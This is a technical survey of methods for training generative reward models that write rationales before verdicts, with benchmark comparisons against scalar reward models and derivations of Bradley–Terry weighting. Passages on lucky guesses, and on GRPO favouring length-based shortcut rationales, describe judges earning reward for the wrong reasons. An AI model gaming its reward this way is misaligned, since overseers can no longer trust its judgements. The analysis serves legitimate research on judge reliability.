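In *Think-RM*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether long rationales make a better warm start than short ones. They had the reasoning model QwQ-32B write ten rationales for each pair in HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset of human choices. They kept the longest rationale that led to the right verdict and dropped the pair if none did, which left about 6,000 pairs. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate these rationales, followed by GRPO with the 0-or-1 reward.

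Long rationales tend to revisit earlier judgements. In one of the paper's examples, the rationale first favours recipe B, then points out that the Indonesian dish typically uses a sweet soy sauce that only recipe A includes. Training on the longest correct rationale gave higher accuracy than training on the shortest on every benchmark. It also made the judge wordy, which the reinforcement learning stage partly corrected. On RM-Bench, a test with small errors planted in otherwise good answers, the average judgement shrank from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800 while accuracy stayed at 75%.

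HelpSteer2-Preference also records how strongly annotators preferred the winner, on a scale from −3 to 3 without zero. In a second version, Hong and colleagues had the judge predict this value and gave it a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0.5 if only the sign was correct.

### Self-Principled Critique Tuning

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-GRM, their judge that writes its own principles, without rationales from a stronger reasoning model. They call the method Self-Principled Critique Tuning. Its first stage, rejective fine-tuning, builds a training set by filtering:

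1. An untrained judge evaluates each set of answers several times.
2. A program discards the judgements that disagree with the label.
3. It also discards any example on which every judgement was right, because the judge has little to learn from it.
4. Some examples are too hard for the judge to get right in a few attempts. The team therefore also samples judgements with the best answer revealed in the prompt, and keeps those that reach the right result.

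The judge, which starts as Google's Gemma-2-27B, then learns to imitate the remaining judgements. Because the hints in step 4 reveal the winner, the judge sometimes skips the analysis, especially on reasoning tasks. Leaving out the hinted judgements lowered the average score on four benchmarks by 0.8 points, while leaving out the unhinted ones lowered it by 1.4. RM-R1's teacher models were also given the label, so their rationales may have the same weakness.

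The second stage uses GRPO. A judgement gets a reward of +1 if it scores the best answer strictly higher than every other answer, and −1 otherwise. A tie therefore counts as an error, which discourages the judge from giving every answer the same score. For examples with a single answer, the score must match the known one. The team used no reward for correct formatting and relied on a stronger penalty for drifting from the reference model. According to Whitehouse and colleagues, the first stage used 1.27 million examples and the second used 237,000.

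### A judge for stories

The tests so far mix open-ended answers with many maths, code and factual questions. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) trained a judge only for stories. Professional screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each written for a given plot outline and set of characters. Gemini-2.5-Pro then judged every pair in both orders and agreed with the screenwriters both times on only about 1,400 pairs, roughly a third. The judge being trained, a Qwen2.5-Instruct model, first learned to imitate Gemini's rationales for those pairs. GRPO then trained it on the remaining human-labelled pairs, together with machine-labelled pairs on which several strong models agreed in both orders.

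The team also weighted the rewards by the judge's confidence, measured by how spread out its token probabilities were. Correct verdicts earned +1.5 if they were low-confidence but +0.5 if they were high-confidence, because the judge had little left to learn from those. Wrong verdicts earned −1 if they were low-confidence and −1.5 if they were high-confidence.

On 500 new pairs, the 32-billion-parameter judge agreed with the screenwriters 63.1% of the time after imitation and 68.3% after GRPO. GRPO added 6.3 points for the 7-billion-parameter version and 4.9 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Without special training, Gemini-2.5-Pro agreed with them 60.0% of the time and Claude 4 Sonnet 62.0%. With 500 pairs, the margin of error is about four points either way, so the ranking of the three sizes is uncertain, but GRPO helped all of them.

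A scalar model of the same size reached 54.1%, hardly better than guessing. The scalar model in the Con-J experiments did better on creative writing, agreeing with human labels 69.4% of the time on poems, headlines and similar tasks. The two test sets differ, but the storytelling baseline was probably weak for a scalar model. This also weakens the paper's evidence from policy training, in which people preferred stories from the policy trained with the generative judge over stories from the one trained with the scalar model 62.7% of the time.

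### Comparison with scalar models

All of these judges beat a scalar model in their authors' main comparison, but the comparisons aren't equally fair.

| Judge | Starting model | Test | Judge (%) | Scalar model (%) | Same starting model for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | PPE | 69.6 | 67.5 | No |
| RM-R1 | Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | Average of three benchmarks | 81.2 | 78.8 | No |
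| Think-RM | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | RewardBench | 86.4 | 78.1 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-GRM | Gemma-2-27B | Average of four benchmarks | 69.9 | 68.6 | Yes |
| Storytelling judge | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Screenwriters' choices | 68.3 | 54.1 | Yes |

The storytelling judge has the largest lead, but the scalar model it was compared with barely beat guessing. Think-RM has the next largest lead, but its scalar baseline was trained on only 6,000 pairs. Hong and colleagues attribute the baseline's weak results to the small dataset, so the gap might shrink with more data. RM-R1's lead depends on model size, as its 7-billion-parameter version averaged 73.9%, below the 77.5% of an 8-billion-parameter scalar model.

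DeepSeek's scalar model did better than the generative judges on PPE's human choices, the part of these tests that records ordinary users' preferences most directly. It scored 68.3%, against 64.7% for DeepSeek-GRM and 66.3% for J1, which is more than twice the scalar model's size. DeepSeek-GRM has a higher average than the scalar model because of its results on RewardBench and on RMB, another benchmark of answer comparisons. On RMB it scored 69.0%, against the scalar model's 57.9%. Feng and colleagues, who weight the judge's training by the Bradley–Terry likelihood, report even less favourable results for training a judge to match the labels.

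### Which starting point the recipe needs

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train a generative judge on over 40,000 comparisons by human annotators, starting from two different models. The first, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, gave poor results. The second was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, a smaller model that Nvidia derived from the same Llama model and trained further on reasoning tasks. JudgeBench, the second test in the table, measures how often a judge picks the correct one of two answers, so guessing gives 50%.

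| Model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference | RM-Bench (%) | JudgeBench (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Generative judge from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Generative judge from the Nemotron reasoning model | 82.7 | 75.1 |
| Scalar model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.5 | 68.9 |

The team concluded that a generative judge has to start from a model that already reasons before it answers. But J1, which started from the same Llama model and had no distillation stage, also reached 82.7% on RM-Bench, up from 69.5% before training.

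The two set-ups used different data and rewards, which might explain this. J1's data included 5,000 maths problems with clear-cut labels, while the HelpSteer3 annotators also considered things like comments in code, which neither benchmark rewards. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the judge predicts a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). Its reward is minus the total distance between its predictions and the human values. Suppose the annotators gave scores of 4 and 2 and a ranking of 2. A judge that predicts 3, 3 and 3 loses only three points, while one that favours the wrong answer with 2, 4 and 5 loses seven. A model that reasons poorly could therefore improve its reward by staying near the middle of the scale, whereas J1's reward requires it to choose one of the answers.

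Starting from the reasoning model also helped unevenly. The resulting judge scored 20.6 points higher than the one that started from Llama on RM-Bench's maths questions and 14 points higher on code, but only 7 points higher on chat and no higher on safety. It beat the scalar model on maths and code but only matched it on chat, where answers are open-ended, at 73.7% against 73.6%.

The judge also took 3,264 hours to train on an eight-GPU machine, compared with 30 for the scalar model, and each judgement needs over 100 times as much computation. Wang and colleagues consider such judges much less practical for RLHF, and they used scalar models to train their own policies. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) addresses the same problem with one model that can switch between a quick scalar score and a long rationale.

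Several papers report accuracy at more than one stage of training, which gives a better idea of what each stage contributes.

| Judge and test | Before (%) | After imitation (%) | After GRPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| J1 70B, PPE | 65.8 | – | 69.6 |
| DeepSeek-GRM without filtered judgements, four benchmarks | 66.1 | – | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM with filtered judgements, four benchmarks | 66.1 | 68.8 | 69.9 |
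| Think-RM, RewardBench | 71.0 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| Think-RM, RM-Bench | 63.8 | 75.2 | 75.1 |
| Think-RM, held-out HelpSteer2 pairs | 67.5 | 74.9 | 81.5 |
| Storytelling judge 32B, screenwriters' choices | – | 63.1 | 68.3 |

J1 and DeepSeek-GRM both improved under GRPO without an imitation stage, and DeepSeek-GRM scored only 1.2 points lower than it did with one. Llama's poor result in HelpSteer3-Preference shows that skipping imitation doesn't always work. Think-RM got nearly all of its improvement on unfamiliar benchmarks from imitating a strong reasoning model. GRPO then added 5 to 7 points on new pairs from the same source as the training data, but at most about one point on other benchmarks. The evidence comes from few systems, but it tentatively suggests that imitation teaches a judge to reason in general, while GRPO mostly fits it to a particular group of annotators. That fit may be what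 a developer wants in a judge of stories.

### One model as policy and judge

In *URPO* (2026), Lu, Wang and colleagues give both roles to one model and train them together, as *DeepSeek-V4* also does. They describe the method in more detail. Each training batch mixes three kinds of data:

- **Maths and code problems.** The model writes answers, and a program checks them.
- **Preference data.** The model scores two or more answers with a known ranking, and its reward depends on how well its scores reproduce that ranking.
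- **Open-ended requests.** The model writes eight answers, then reads all eight in one prompt and scores them. These scores are the rewards for the answers.

The reward for the preference data is Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between two rankings. For $N$ answers with predicted scores $s_i$ and true ranks $g_i$, where a higher number means a better answer in both cases, it is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{sign}\big[(s_i-s_j)(g_i-g_j)\big]$$

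Each pair of answers in the right order adds 1 to the sum, and each pair in the wrong order subtracts 1. Four stories form six pairs. If the judge swaps two neighbouring stories, five pairs are right and one is wrong, so the reward is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. With only two answers, τ is +1 for the right order, −1 for the wrong order and 0 for a tie, which is almost the same as the ordinary method.

For the first 100 steps, the team left out open-ended requests so that the model could learn to judge before its judgements were used as rewards. Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.61 on AlpacaEval before training and 44.84 after training with this method. Training it with a separate judge gave 42.24 when the judge was generative and 36.40 when it was scalar, so only the combined method improved the score much.

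Lu and colleagues also report that their model became a better judge than the separate one, scoring 85.15% on RewardBench against 83.55%. But the 85.15% comes from a training run without open-ended requests, in which the model never scored its own answers. That model reached only 31.43 on AlpacaEval. The better judging must therefore come from adding maths and code problems to the preference data, which a developer could also do for a separate judge. Without human preference data, the RewardBench score fell to 62.39%.

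Training collapsed when the team started from the Llama-3.1-8B base model, but succeeded when they started from a version that had received extensive extra training on reasoning data. J1's training didn't collapse when it started from the chat version of the same model. Some earlier training therefore seems necessary, but it needn't come from a reasoning model.

### When a guess earns the full reward

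This recipe can reward a judge for guessing. A judge that can't tell which of two stories is better still picks the right one half the time. Its eight guesses all agree in only 1 group out of 128, so nearly every such group produces nonzero advantages and trains the judge on noise. RLVR on maths mostly avoids this because a policy that can't solve a problem rarely guesses the right number, so all eight of its answers are usually wrong and the weights don't change.

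Suppose 40% of a judge's rationales are sound and lead to the labelled answer 90% of the time, while the other 60% are empty and lead to it 50% of the time. Then 66% of all judgements earn the reward, and 45% of those have an empty rationale. Training still favours sound rationales on average, because their mean advantage is about +0.51, compared with −0.34 for empty ones, but it needs many more examples.

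Disagreement among readers makes this worse. If 70% of readers prefer story A, a perfect rationale for A is rewarded only 20 percentage points more often than a coin toss. In maths, the difference would be close to 100 points. The recipe therefore gives its weakest signal on matters of taste, where developers most need a judge. It can also reinforce shortcuts. If choosing the longer story matches the label in 65% of pairs and careful reading matches it in only 60%, GRPO will favour rationales based on length.

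Some of the variants reward lucky guesses less often. A judge that guesses independently in each order of the two responses earns J1's strict reward a quarter of the time, and a random ranking of four stories earns the full Kendall reward once in 24 attempts. The confidence weighting in the storytelling judge may do the opposite, because it gives three times as much reward for a correct verdict made with low confidence as for one made with high confidence, and low-confidence correct verdicts are the most likely to be lucky guesses. None of these rewards depends on the judge's rationale, so other methods score the rationale as well as the verdict.

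## Weighting the judge's training by the Bradley–Terry likelihood

A 0-or-1 reward depends only on whether the judge's verdict matched the label, not on how far the judge was from ranking the pair correctly. The Bradley–Terry loss does depend on that distance, so it corrects a scalar model most strongly on its worst mistakes. *Dual-Weighted Reinforcement Learning for Generative Preference Modeling* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2025) uses the Bradley–Terry likelihood as the training objective for a judge that writes rationales. The paper was published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, when the method was renamed Bradley–Terry Policy Optimization, the "policy" being the judge.

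### A rationale first, then the probability of "Yes"

The judge reads one answer at a time, in a two-turn dialogue. The first request asks it to evaluate some quality of the answer, such as its helpfulness, and the judge writes a rationale. The second asks for a "Yes" or "No" verdict, for example on whether the answer is helpful and harmless. A program adds this second question to the rationale, runs the network once over the whole text and reads the probability that the next token would be "Yes", so the judge never writes the verdict itself.

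This avoids format errors, which are common in small models. When a judge must write its score inside special tags, a missing tag makes the judgement useless, and Feng and colleagues had to try several kinds of tag for their baseline judges. The two turns also separate the rationale from the score, so training can treat them differently.

The probability of "Yes" then serves as the answer's strength in the Bradley–Terry model. With $p^+$ for the preferred answer and $p^-$ for the rejected one,

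$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{p^+}{p^+ + p^-}$$

Only the ratio of the two probabilities of "Yes" matters, so 0.8 and 0.4 give the preferred answer a two-in-three chance of winning, and so do 0.08 and 0.04. For a lighthouse story, the right probability of "Yes" is therefore whatever predicts the comparisons best. But because this probability serves as the story's strength and can't exceed 1, the judge can predict a preference with high confidence only if it gives the losing story a low probability. A 90% chance requires 0.11 or less for the losing story, even if that story is quite good.

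### Why the likelihood is hard to maximise

Preference data contain prompts, answers and labels, but no rationales. The rationale is therefore a latent variable, meaning a quantity that affects the outcome but is missing from the data. The judge could write very many different rationales for the same answer, and the probability of "Yes" is an average over all of them:

$$p(y) = \sum_z P(z \mid x,y)\,q(z) = \mathbb{E}_z[q(z)]$$

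Here $q(z)$ is the probability of "Yes" after the rationale $z$. Putting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a ratio of expectations:

$$P(y^+ \text{ beats } y^-) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[q(z^+)]}{\mathbb{E}[q(z^+)] + \mathbb{E}[q(z^-)]}$$

The usual way to train with a latent variable relies on Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. If the likelihood is a single average, training can raise the average logarithm, which is easy to estimate from samples, and the true log-likelihood can never be lower than that. But the logarithm of this ratio contains two averages, and one has a minus sign:

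$$\log P = \log \mathbb{E}[q(z^+)] - \log\big(\mathbb{E}[q(z^+)] + \mathbb{E}[q(z^-)]\big)$$

Jensen's inequality puts a floor under the first term and a ceiling over the second, so together they give no bound at all.

Suppose the average probability of "Yes" is 0.5 for both answers. The true log-likelihood is then log 0.5, or −0.69. If the judge always gives the preferred answer 0.5 but gives the rejected one 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, the average logarithm is −0.61, which is too high. If the preferred answer's probability varies this way instead and the rejected answer's stays at 0.5, the average is −1.12, which is too low. A judge trained on the average logarithm could therefore improve its objective by becoming more erratic about rejected answers, without ranking any pair better.

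Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, avoid the problem by having the judge write one rationale for all the answers to a prompt. The likelihood is then a single average over rationales, so Jensen's inequality gives a valid lower bound on the log-likelihood. In their system, LatentRM, the judge writes a rubric, evaluates each answer and scores it from 0 to 10. A scalar model then reads the whole text and produces the final scores. The reward for a rationale is the log-probability that the scalar model assigns to the human ranking given that rationale.

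The drawback is that the judge must see all the answers together. Song, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *IRPM* that when a judge reads a set of answers, its scores can shift as the set changes. Feng and colleagues' judge avoids this problem because it reads each answer alone.

### The two weights

Without a usable bound, Feng and colleagues estimate the gradient of the log-likelihood directly. The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises that quantity fastest. Differentiating $\log P = \log p^+ - \log(p^+ + p^-)$ gives

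$$\nabla \log P = \nabla \log p^+ - \frac{\nabla p^+ + \nabla p^-}{p^+ + p^-}$$

Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the terms can be collected into

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{p^-}{p^+ + p^-}\,\big(\nabla \log p^+ - \nabla \log p^-\big)$$

The term in brackets raises the preferred answer's score and lowers the rejected one's. The fraction in front, which Feng and colleagues call the misalignment weight, sets how strongly it does so. As with a scalar model, this weight equals the probability the judge currently gives to the wrong order. The weight is 0.1 when the preferred answer averages 0.9 and the rejected one 0.1, and it is 0.9 when those averages are swapped.

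The training program estimates both averages from a few sampled rationales. Because of a misprint, the paper's formula for this estimate has the preferred answer's probabilities ($p^+$) in the numerator, but the derivation requires $p^-$. With $p^+$ in the numerator, training would concentrate on the pairs that the judge already ranks correctly.

The other weight comes from $\nabla \log p$. The average $p$ can rise in two ways: the judge can give "Yes" a higher probability after the same rationales, or it can write favourable rationales more often. Differentiating the average produces one term for each:

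$$\nabla p = \mathbb{E}_z\big[q(z)\,\big(\nabla \log q(z) + \nabla \log P(z \mid x,y)\big)\big]$$

Dividing by $p$ and replacing both averages with $n$ sampled rationales gives

$$\nabla \log p \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\big(\nabla \log q(z_i) + \nabla \log P(z_i \mid x,y)\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{q(z_i)}{\sum_j q(z_j)}$$

The weights $w_i$ are self-normalised, so they add up to 1 for each answer. A rationale that supports a high score gets a large share of the total weight.

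Suppose the judge writes two rationales for each of two lighthouse stories. For the preferred story, the probabilities of "Yes" are 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.6. For the rejected story, they are 0.6 and 0.3, which average 0.45. The misalignment weight is 0.45/(0.6 + 0.45), or about 0.43. When training the rationales, the October version subtracts the average weight, $1/n$, from each $w_i$. Without this subtraction, training would make every rationale sampled for the preferred story more probable, even a poor one.

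| Story | Probability of "Yes" | Rationale weight | Push on the rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.8 | 0.67 | +0.07 |
| Preferred | 0.4 | 0.33 | −0.07 |
| Rejected | 0.6 | 0.67 | −0.07 |
| Rejected | 0.3 | 0.33 | +0.07 |

The last column is the misalignment weight times the difference between the rationale weight and 0.5, with the sign reversed for the rejected story. The judge learns to write more rationales like the favourable one for the preferred story and the critical one for the rejected story. It sees one story at a time and never sees the label, so it has to base its praise or criticism on something in the text that separates preferred stories from rejected ones.

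The method can also learn from pairs that an ordinary judge learns nothing from because all its judgements are wrong. Suppose four rationales for a preferred story give "Yes" probabilities of 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, while the rejected story averages 0.9. The misalignment weight is 0.98, and the first rationale gets a weight of 0.57 against 0.14 for each of the others. Training therefore strongly reinforces the first rationale, although its higher probability may have been luck.

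### Disagreement and wrong labels

The misalignment weight also lets the Bradley–Terry loss preserve a 70–30 split among readers. Suppose seven of ten readers prefer story A to story B, and the judge gives A a probability $P$ of being preferred. Each of the seven labels for A pushes the judge towards A with a weight of $1-P$, and each of the three labels for B pushes it towards B with a weight of $P$. The pushes balance when $7(1-P) = 3P$, which gives $P = 0.7$. Without the weight, the total push towards A would always be larger, and training would drive $P$ towards 1.

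Wrong labels have the same effect. If one label in ten is an error, the judge's probability for the better response settles at 0.9 instead of 1, so random errors make it less confident but don't reverse its verdicts. This calculation assumes many labels for the same comparison, though, and most datasets have one per pair. Correct labels on similar pairs then have to offset the error, and a network large enough to memorise single pairs can fit the wrong label anyway. Until the network memorises a mislabelled pair, that pair gets one of the largest weights in the batch, because the judge gives the labelled winner a low probability.

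### Estimating the weights from four rationales

Feng and colleagues sample four rationales per answer, each up to 1,000 tokens. Every update to the judge changes the "Yes" probabilities, which are also the rewards for its rationales, so the October version alternates between two steps. The first trains the scoring by ordinary gradient descent on the probability of "Yes", with the rationales held fixed. The second recomputes both weights and trains the rationales with a clipped objective like GRPO's. To save memory, Feng and colleagues drop the penalty for drifting from a reference model, since the judge is used only for judging.

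Four samples give only a rough estimate of either weight. Both weights are ratios of averages, so their estimates are biased, although the bias disappears as the number of samples grows. The bias is small even in a bad case. Suppose the preferred answer gets "Yes" probabilities of 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance, and the rejected one always gets 0.5. The true misalignment weight is 0.5, and the average estimate from four rationales is 0.52. Single estimates range from 0.36 to 0.83, with a typical error of about 0.12, so noise is a bigger problem than bias, although some of the noise averages out over a batch of many pairs.

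### A factor on the reward cancels

It might seem simpler to keep GRPO and multiply each judgement's reward by the misalignment weight. This wouldn't work, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. If every reward in a group is multiplied by the same positive factor $c$, the differences from the mean and the standard deviation both grow by $c$:

$$\frac{c\,r_i - c\,\mathrm{mean}(r)}{c\,\mathrm{std}(r)} = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

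In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report that their training code gave pairwise judges of creative writing a reward of 1 for a correct verdict. To counter position bias, it added 1 to the reward for each correct verdict if the majority of judgements was right in both orders of the two stories. All correct judgements in a group therefore earned the same reward, either 1 or 2, depending on the pair. If five of eight judgements are correct, the advantages are +0.77 for the correct ones and −1.29 for the wrong ones with either reward, so the bonus had no effect apart from that of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

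The judges improved anyway with this recipe. A 4-billion-parameter judge went from 60.0% to 83.2% agreement with the reference judge, but Raychev and colleagues don't attribute any of this gain to the bonus. A logged average reward would still have risen when the judge became more consistent, which could have made the bonus appear to work.

The misalignment weight is the same for every judgement of a pair, so if it scaled the rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation would cancel it. A bonus that differed between judgements in the group would not cancel. The weight therefore has to multiply the update after the division. The October version of Feng and colleagues' method places the weight in front of the whole clipped objective and doesn't divide by the standard deviation at all.

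The March 2026 revision trains the rationales with GRPO's standard formula, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This division also cancels the denominator of the self-normalised weights, so the advantages are the same as if the raw probabilities of "Yes" had been the rewards. With two rationales, the advantages are always +1 and −1, whether the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4 or 0.51 and 0.49, so the size of the gap no longer matters. The misalignment weight still distinguishes between preference pairs if it multiplies these advantages.

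Song and colleagues' *IRPM* extends the Bradley–Terry model in a different way, but the same division removes its pair weighting. The judge writes several scored judgements for each answer. For a judgement that gives the preferred answer a score of $s^+$, the reward is the average of $\sigma(s^+ - s^-)$ over the scores $s^-$ sampled for the rejected answer. For a judgement of the rejected answer, the reward is higher when the score is lower. GRPO then normalises the rewards separately for each answer.

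Suppose two judgements score the preferred answer 9 and 8, and two others score the rejected answer 2 and 3. The judge is right by a wide margin, and the rewards for the preferred answer are 0.998 and 0.995. Normalisation turns these into +1 and −1, so this pair trains the judge as strongly as one that it ranks wrongly. Song and colleagues do weight the pairs in a cruder way, by leaving some out, which normalisation cannot undo. They trained on about 21,000 of the more than 40,000 comparisons in HelpSteer3-Preference and dropped those where annotators saw little or no difference.

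LatentRM needs no separate pair weight, because Lee and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. The reward is a log-probability, which changes faster with the score gap when the scalar model ranks the pair wrongly. If two rationales lead to gaps of −2 and −1, their rewards differ by 0.81, but if the gaps are 2 and 3, they differ by only 0.08. Dividing by the standard deviation would give the two cases equal weight.

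### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues trained judges on three kinds of preference data:

- **Helpfulness and harmlessness:** 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's collection of human preferences between chatbot answers.
- **Instruction following:** about 14,400 pairs of answers to complicated requests, with preferences from human experts.
- **Maths:** about 16,300 pairs of solutions written by a small mathematical model.

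They used four chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, without first training any of them on a stronger model's rationales. The table shows how often judges based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct picked the preferred answer in held-out pairs.

| Method | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) | Instruction following (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley–Terry model | 67.9 | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| GRAM, without a rationale | 68.7 | 50.2 | 81.0 |
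| GRPO, pairwise | 64.7 | 52.2 | 53.7 |
| GRPO, pointwise | 59.3 | 50.0 | 52.4 |
| Dual-weighted method | 70.4 | 61.4 | 85.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about two numbers in the last row. Its appendix gives 60.1 for instruction following and 87.6 for maths, and lists 61.4 and 85.4 as results of 3-billion-parameter models. The methods rank in the same order with either pair of numbers.

The new method's lead over the scalar model is modest. The test sets have 784 to 1,000 pairs, so each accuracy has a margin of error of two to three and a half points, and several of the differences are smaller than that. But the new method beat the scalar model in all twelve combinations of base model and dataset. Its average gain, calculated from the appendix's figures, was 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness, 1.9 on instruction following and 5.1 on maths.

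The lead over GRPO is much larger, which is strange because most of the judges trained with GRPO did little better than guessing on maths, where taste hardly matters. Their true results may be worse, since Feng and colleagues raised every accuracy below 50% to 50%, reasoning that such results usually come from formatting errors. GRAM reached 81.0% on the same pairs without writing any rationale, so the network could learn to tell the solutions apart, but it did not learn to do so when trained by GRPO with a 0-or-1 reward.

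Unlike GRPO, the new method removes formatting errors, trains the score by direct gradient descent instead of trial and error, and weights the pairs. Feng and colleagues tested the pair weighting separately, with Llama3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Judge based on Llama3.2-3B | Helpfulness and harmlessness (%) | Instruction following (%) | Maths (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-weighted method | 70.5 | 61.4 | 81.6 |
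| The same without the misalignment weight | 59.1 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| Scalar model | 69.2 | 58.7 | 77.2 |
| Scalar model that also reads untrained rationales | 69.1 | 59.6 | 78.1 |

Without the weight, training keeps raising the scores of preferred answers and lowering those of rejected ones, however well the judge already ranks them. Accuracy fell by 11 points on helpfulness and harmlessness and by almost 20 on maths, which left the judge well below the scalar model. It fell by only 3 points on instruction following. These drops are the best evidence that the weight matters, although they come from one small model.

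The evidence that training improves the rationales is weaker. A scalar model gained at most one point from reading rationales written by the untrained Llama model, and the full method scored 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than the scalar model with those rationales. Part of this difference could come from how the judge scores answers. A clearer test would train only the two-turn judge's scoring and leave its rationales unchanged.

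One of the paper's examples suggests treating the judge's rationales with caution. A trained judge rated an answer about making cappuccino 8 out of 10 for harmlessness. Its stated reasons were that the answer didn't explain how to froth the milk or give a ratio of coffee to milk, which are complaints about helpfulness. The answer had won its comparison, and the likelihood depends only on the final probability, so nothing in the training corrects such reasoning.

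### The results of judges trained with ordinary rewards

GRPO's near-chance results are hard to reconcile with other teams' results. Feng and colleagues tested the published 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, which was trained on a stronger model's rationales before reinforcement learning. It scored 62.7% on helpfulness and harmlessness, 52.2% on instruction following and 55.0% on maths, and further training on their data barely changed these scores. Yet Chen and colleagues report that the same model scored 85.2% on RewardBench and 70.2% on RM-Bench. Their strongest version, which has 32 billion parameters and started from a model already distilled on 800,000 reasoning examples, scored 91.8% on RM-Bench's maths questions.

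Larger judges trained with ordinary correctness rewards also do well. In a comparison compiled by Song and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter version of J1 scored 90.3% on RM-Bench, and a Reward Reasoning Model of the same size scored 85.4%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such methods depend on strong base models, supervised rationales and majority voting, none of which their experiments provided except in the RM-R1 test. They had every judge write one rationale with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. They chose this setup to reflect realistic limits on computation, but it puts judges designed for voting at a disadvantage. It may also understate their own method, whose objective averages over many rationales.

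The choice of test also matters. Feng and colleagues tested each judge on the kind of data it had trained on, where scalar models tend to be strong, while RM-R1 was tested on separate benchmarks. Lee and colleagues ran both kinds of test with the same model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, and the same training data. They measured agreement on held-out data with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical.

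| Judge | Held-out data (τ) | RM-Bench (%) | PPE, checkable answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar model | 0.673 | 75.7 | 65.8 |
| Generative judge before training | 0.497 | 77.8 | 67.2 |
| Generative judge rewarded by Kendall's τ | 0.588 | 81.3 | 64.0 |
| Rationale rewarded by τ, with a scalar model trained to read it | 0.706 | 81.7 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 72.1 |

The scalar model clearly beat the generative judge on held-out data, as in Feng and colleagues' tests. The generative judge did better on RM-Bench, but the scalar model was slightly ahead on PPE. Although the generative judge was small and had no warm start, its accuracy didn't fall to chance. Reinforcement learning with a ranking reward can therefore work for a judge this small, at least with a newer base model.

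In both of the last two rows, a scalar model reads the rationale and produces the final scores, but only LatentRM rewards the rationale according to the likelihood of the human ranking. This reward added 0.006 to τ, 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 0.2 on PPE, based on a single training run of each system. On held-out data and PPE, most of the improvement over the generative judge came from letting a scalar model read the rationale. On RM-Bench, that step added only 0.4 points, and most of the gain came from the likelihood reward.

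Neither version of Feng and colleagues' paper uses the judge to train a policy, so its only evidence is accuracy on pairs. Lee and colleagues did train policies, running 100 steps of GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model. A larger model, Qwen3.7-plus, then compared the policies' answers, with a correction for length. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the one trained with the scalar model and 56.9% against the untrained policy. It won 51.5% against the policy trained with the generative judge and 52.0% against the one trained with the τ-rewarded combination. With about 1,000 prompts, the margin of error is roughly three points, so those last two results are compatible with no difference.

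## Rewarding the judge's reasons as well as its verdict

A reward that depends only on the verdict treats two judgements as equally good if they reach the same verdict, even when one gives worse reasons. In one example, a user asked a chatbot for advertisements of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips, to be played in advance to relieve stress. One answer left out the game's name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit. The other named the game and kept to the limit, but dropped the idea of playing in advance. Human experts preferred the second answer, and so did two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o3-mini. o3 checked the length and noticed the missing name. o3-mini praised the emojis and the clear labels, and gave the second answer credit for announcing "Under 100 Characters" without checking whether this was true.

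In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call o3-mini's failure "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, that term usually describes a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. They use it only to mean that a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reasons, and nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

### Measuring agreement with human reasons

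To find out how common such cases are, Wang and colleagues built a test set from HelpSteer3-Preference, whose annotators explained their choices in writing. GPT-5 split the explanations for each comparison into separate points and removed duplicates and vague remarks. The team kept 1,000 comparisons with three to seven points each. The advertising example has four: the missing name, the hashtags, the excess length and the second answer's failure to mention playing in advance.

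The judge lists its five most important reasons before its verdict. Another language model compares them with the human points and gives each possible match a score $s_{ij}$ between 0 (missing or too vague) and 1 (the same point with the same evidence). A program then pairs the two lists one to one in the way that gives the highest total, so one broad reason can't count several times. Rationale consistency is this total divided by the number of human points, averaged over all $N$ comparisons:

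$$RC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|H_k|}\max_{\pi}\sum_{(i,j)\in\pi}s_{ij}$$

Here $H_k$ is the list of human points for comparison $k$, and $\pi$ is a one-to-one pairing. In the advertising example, o3 recovered three of the four points and scored 0.75, while o3-mini scored 0.

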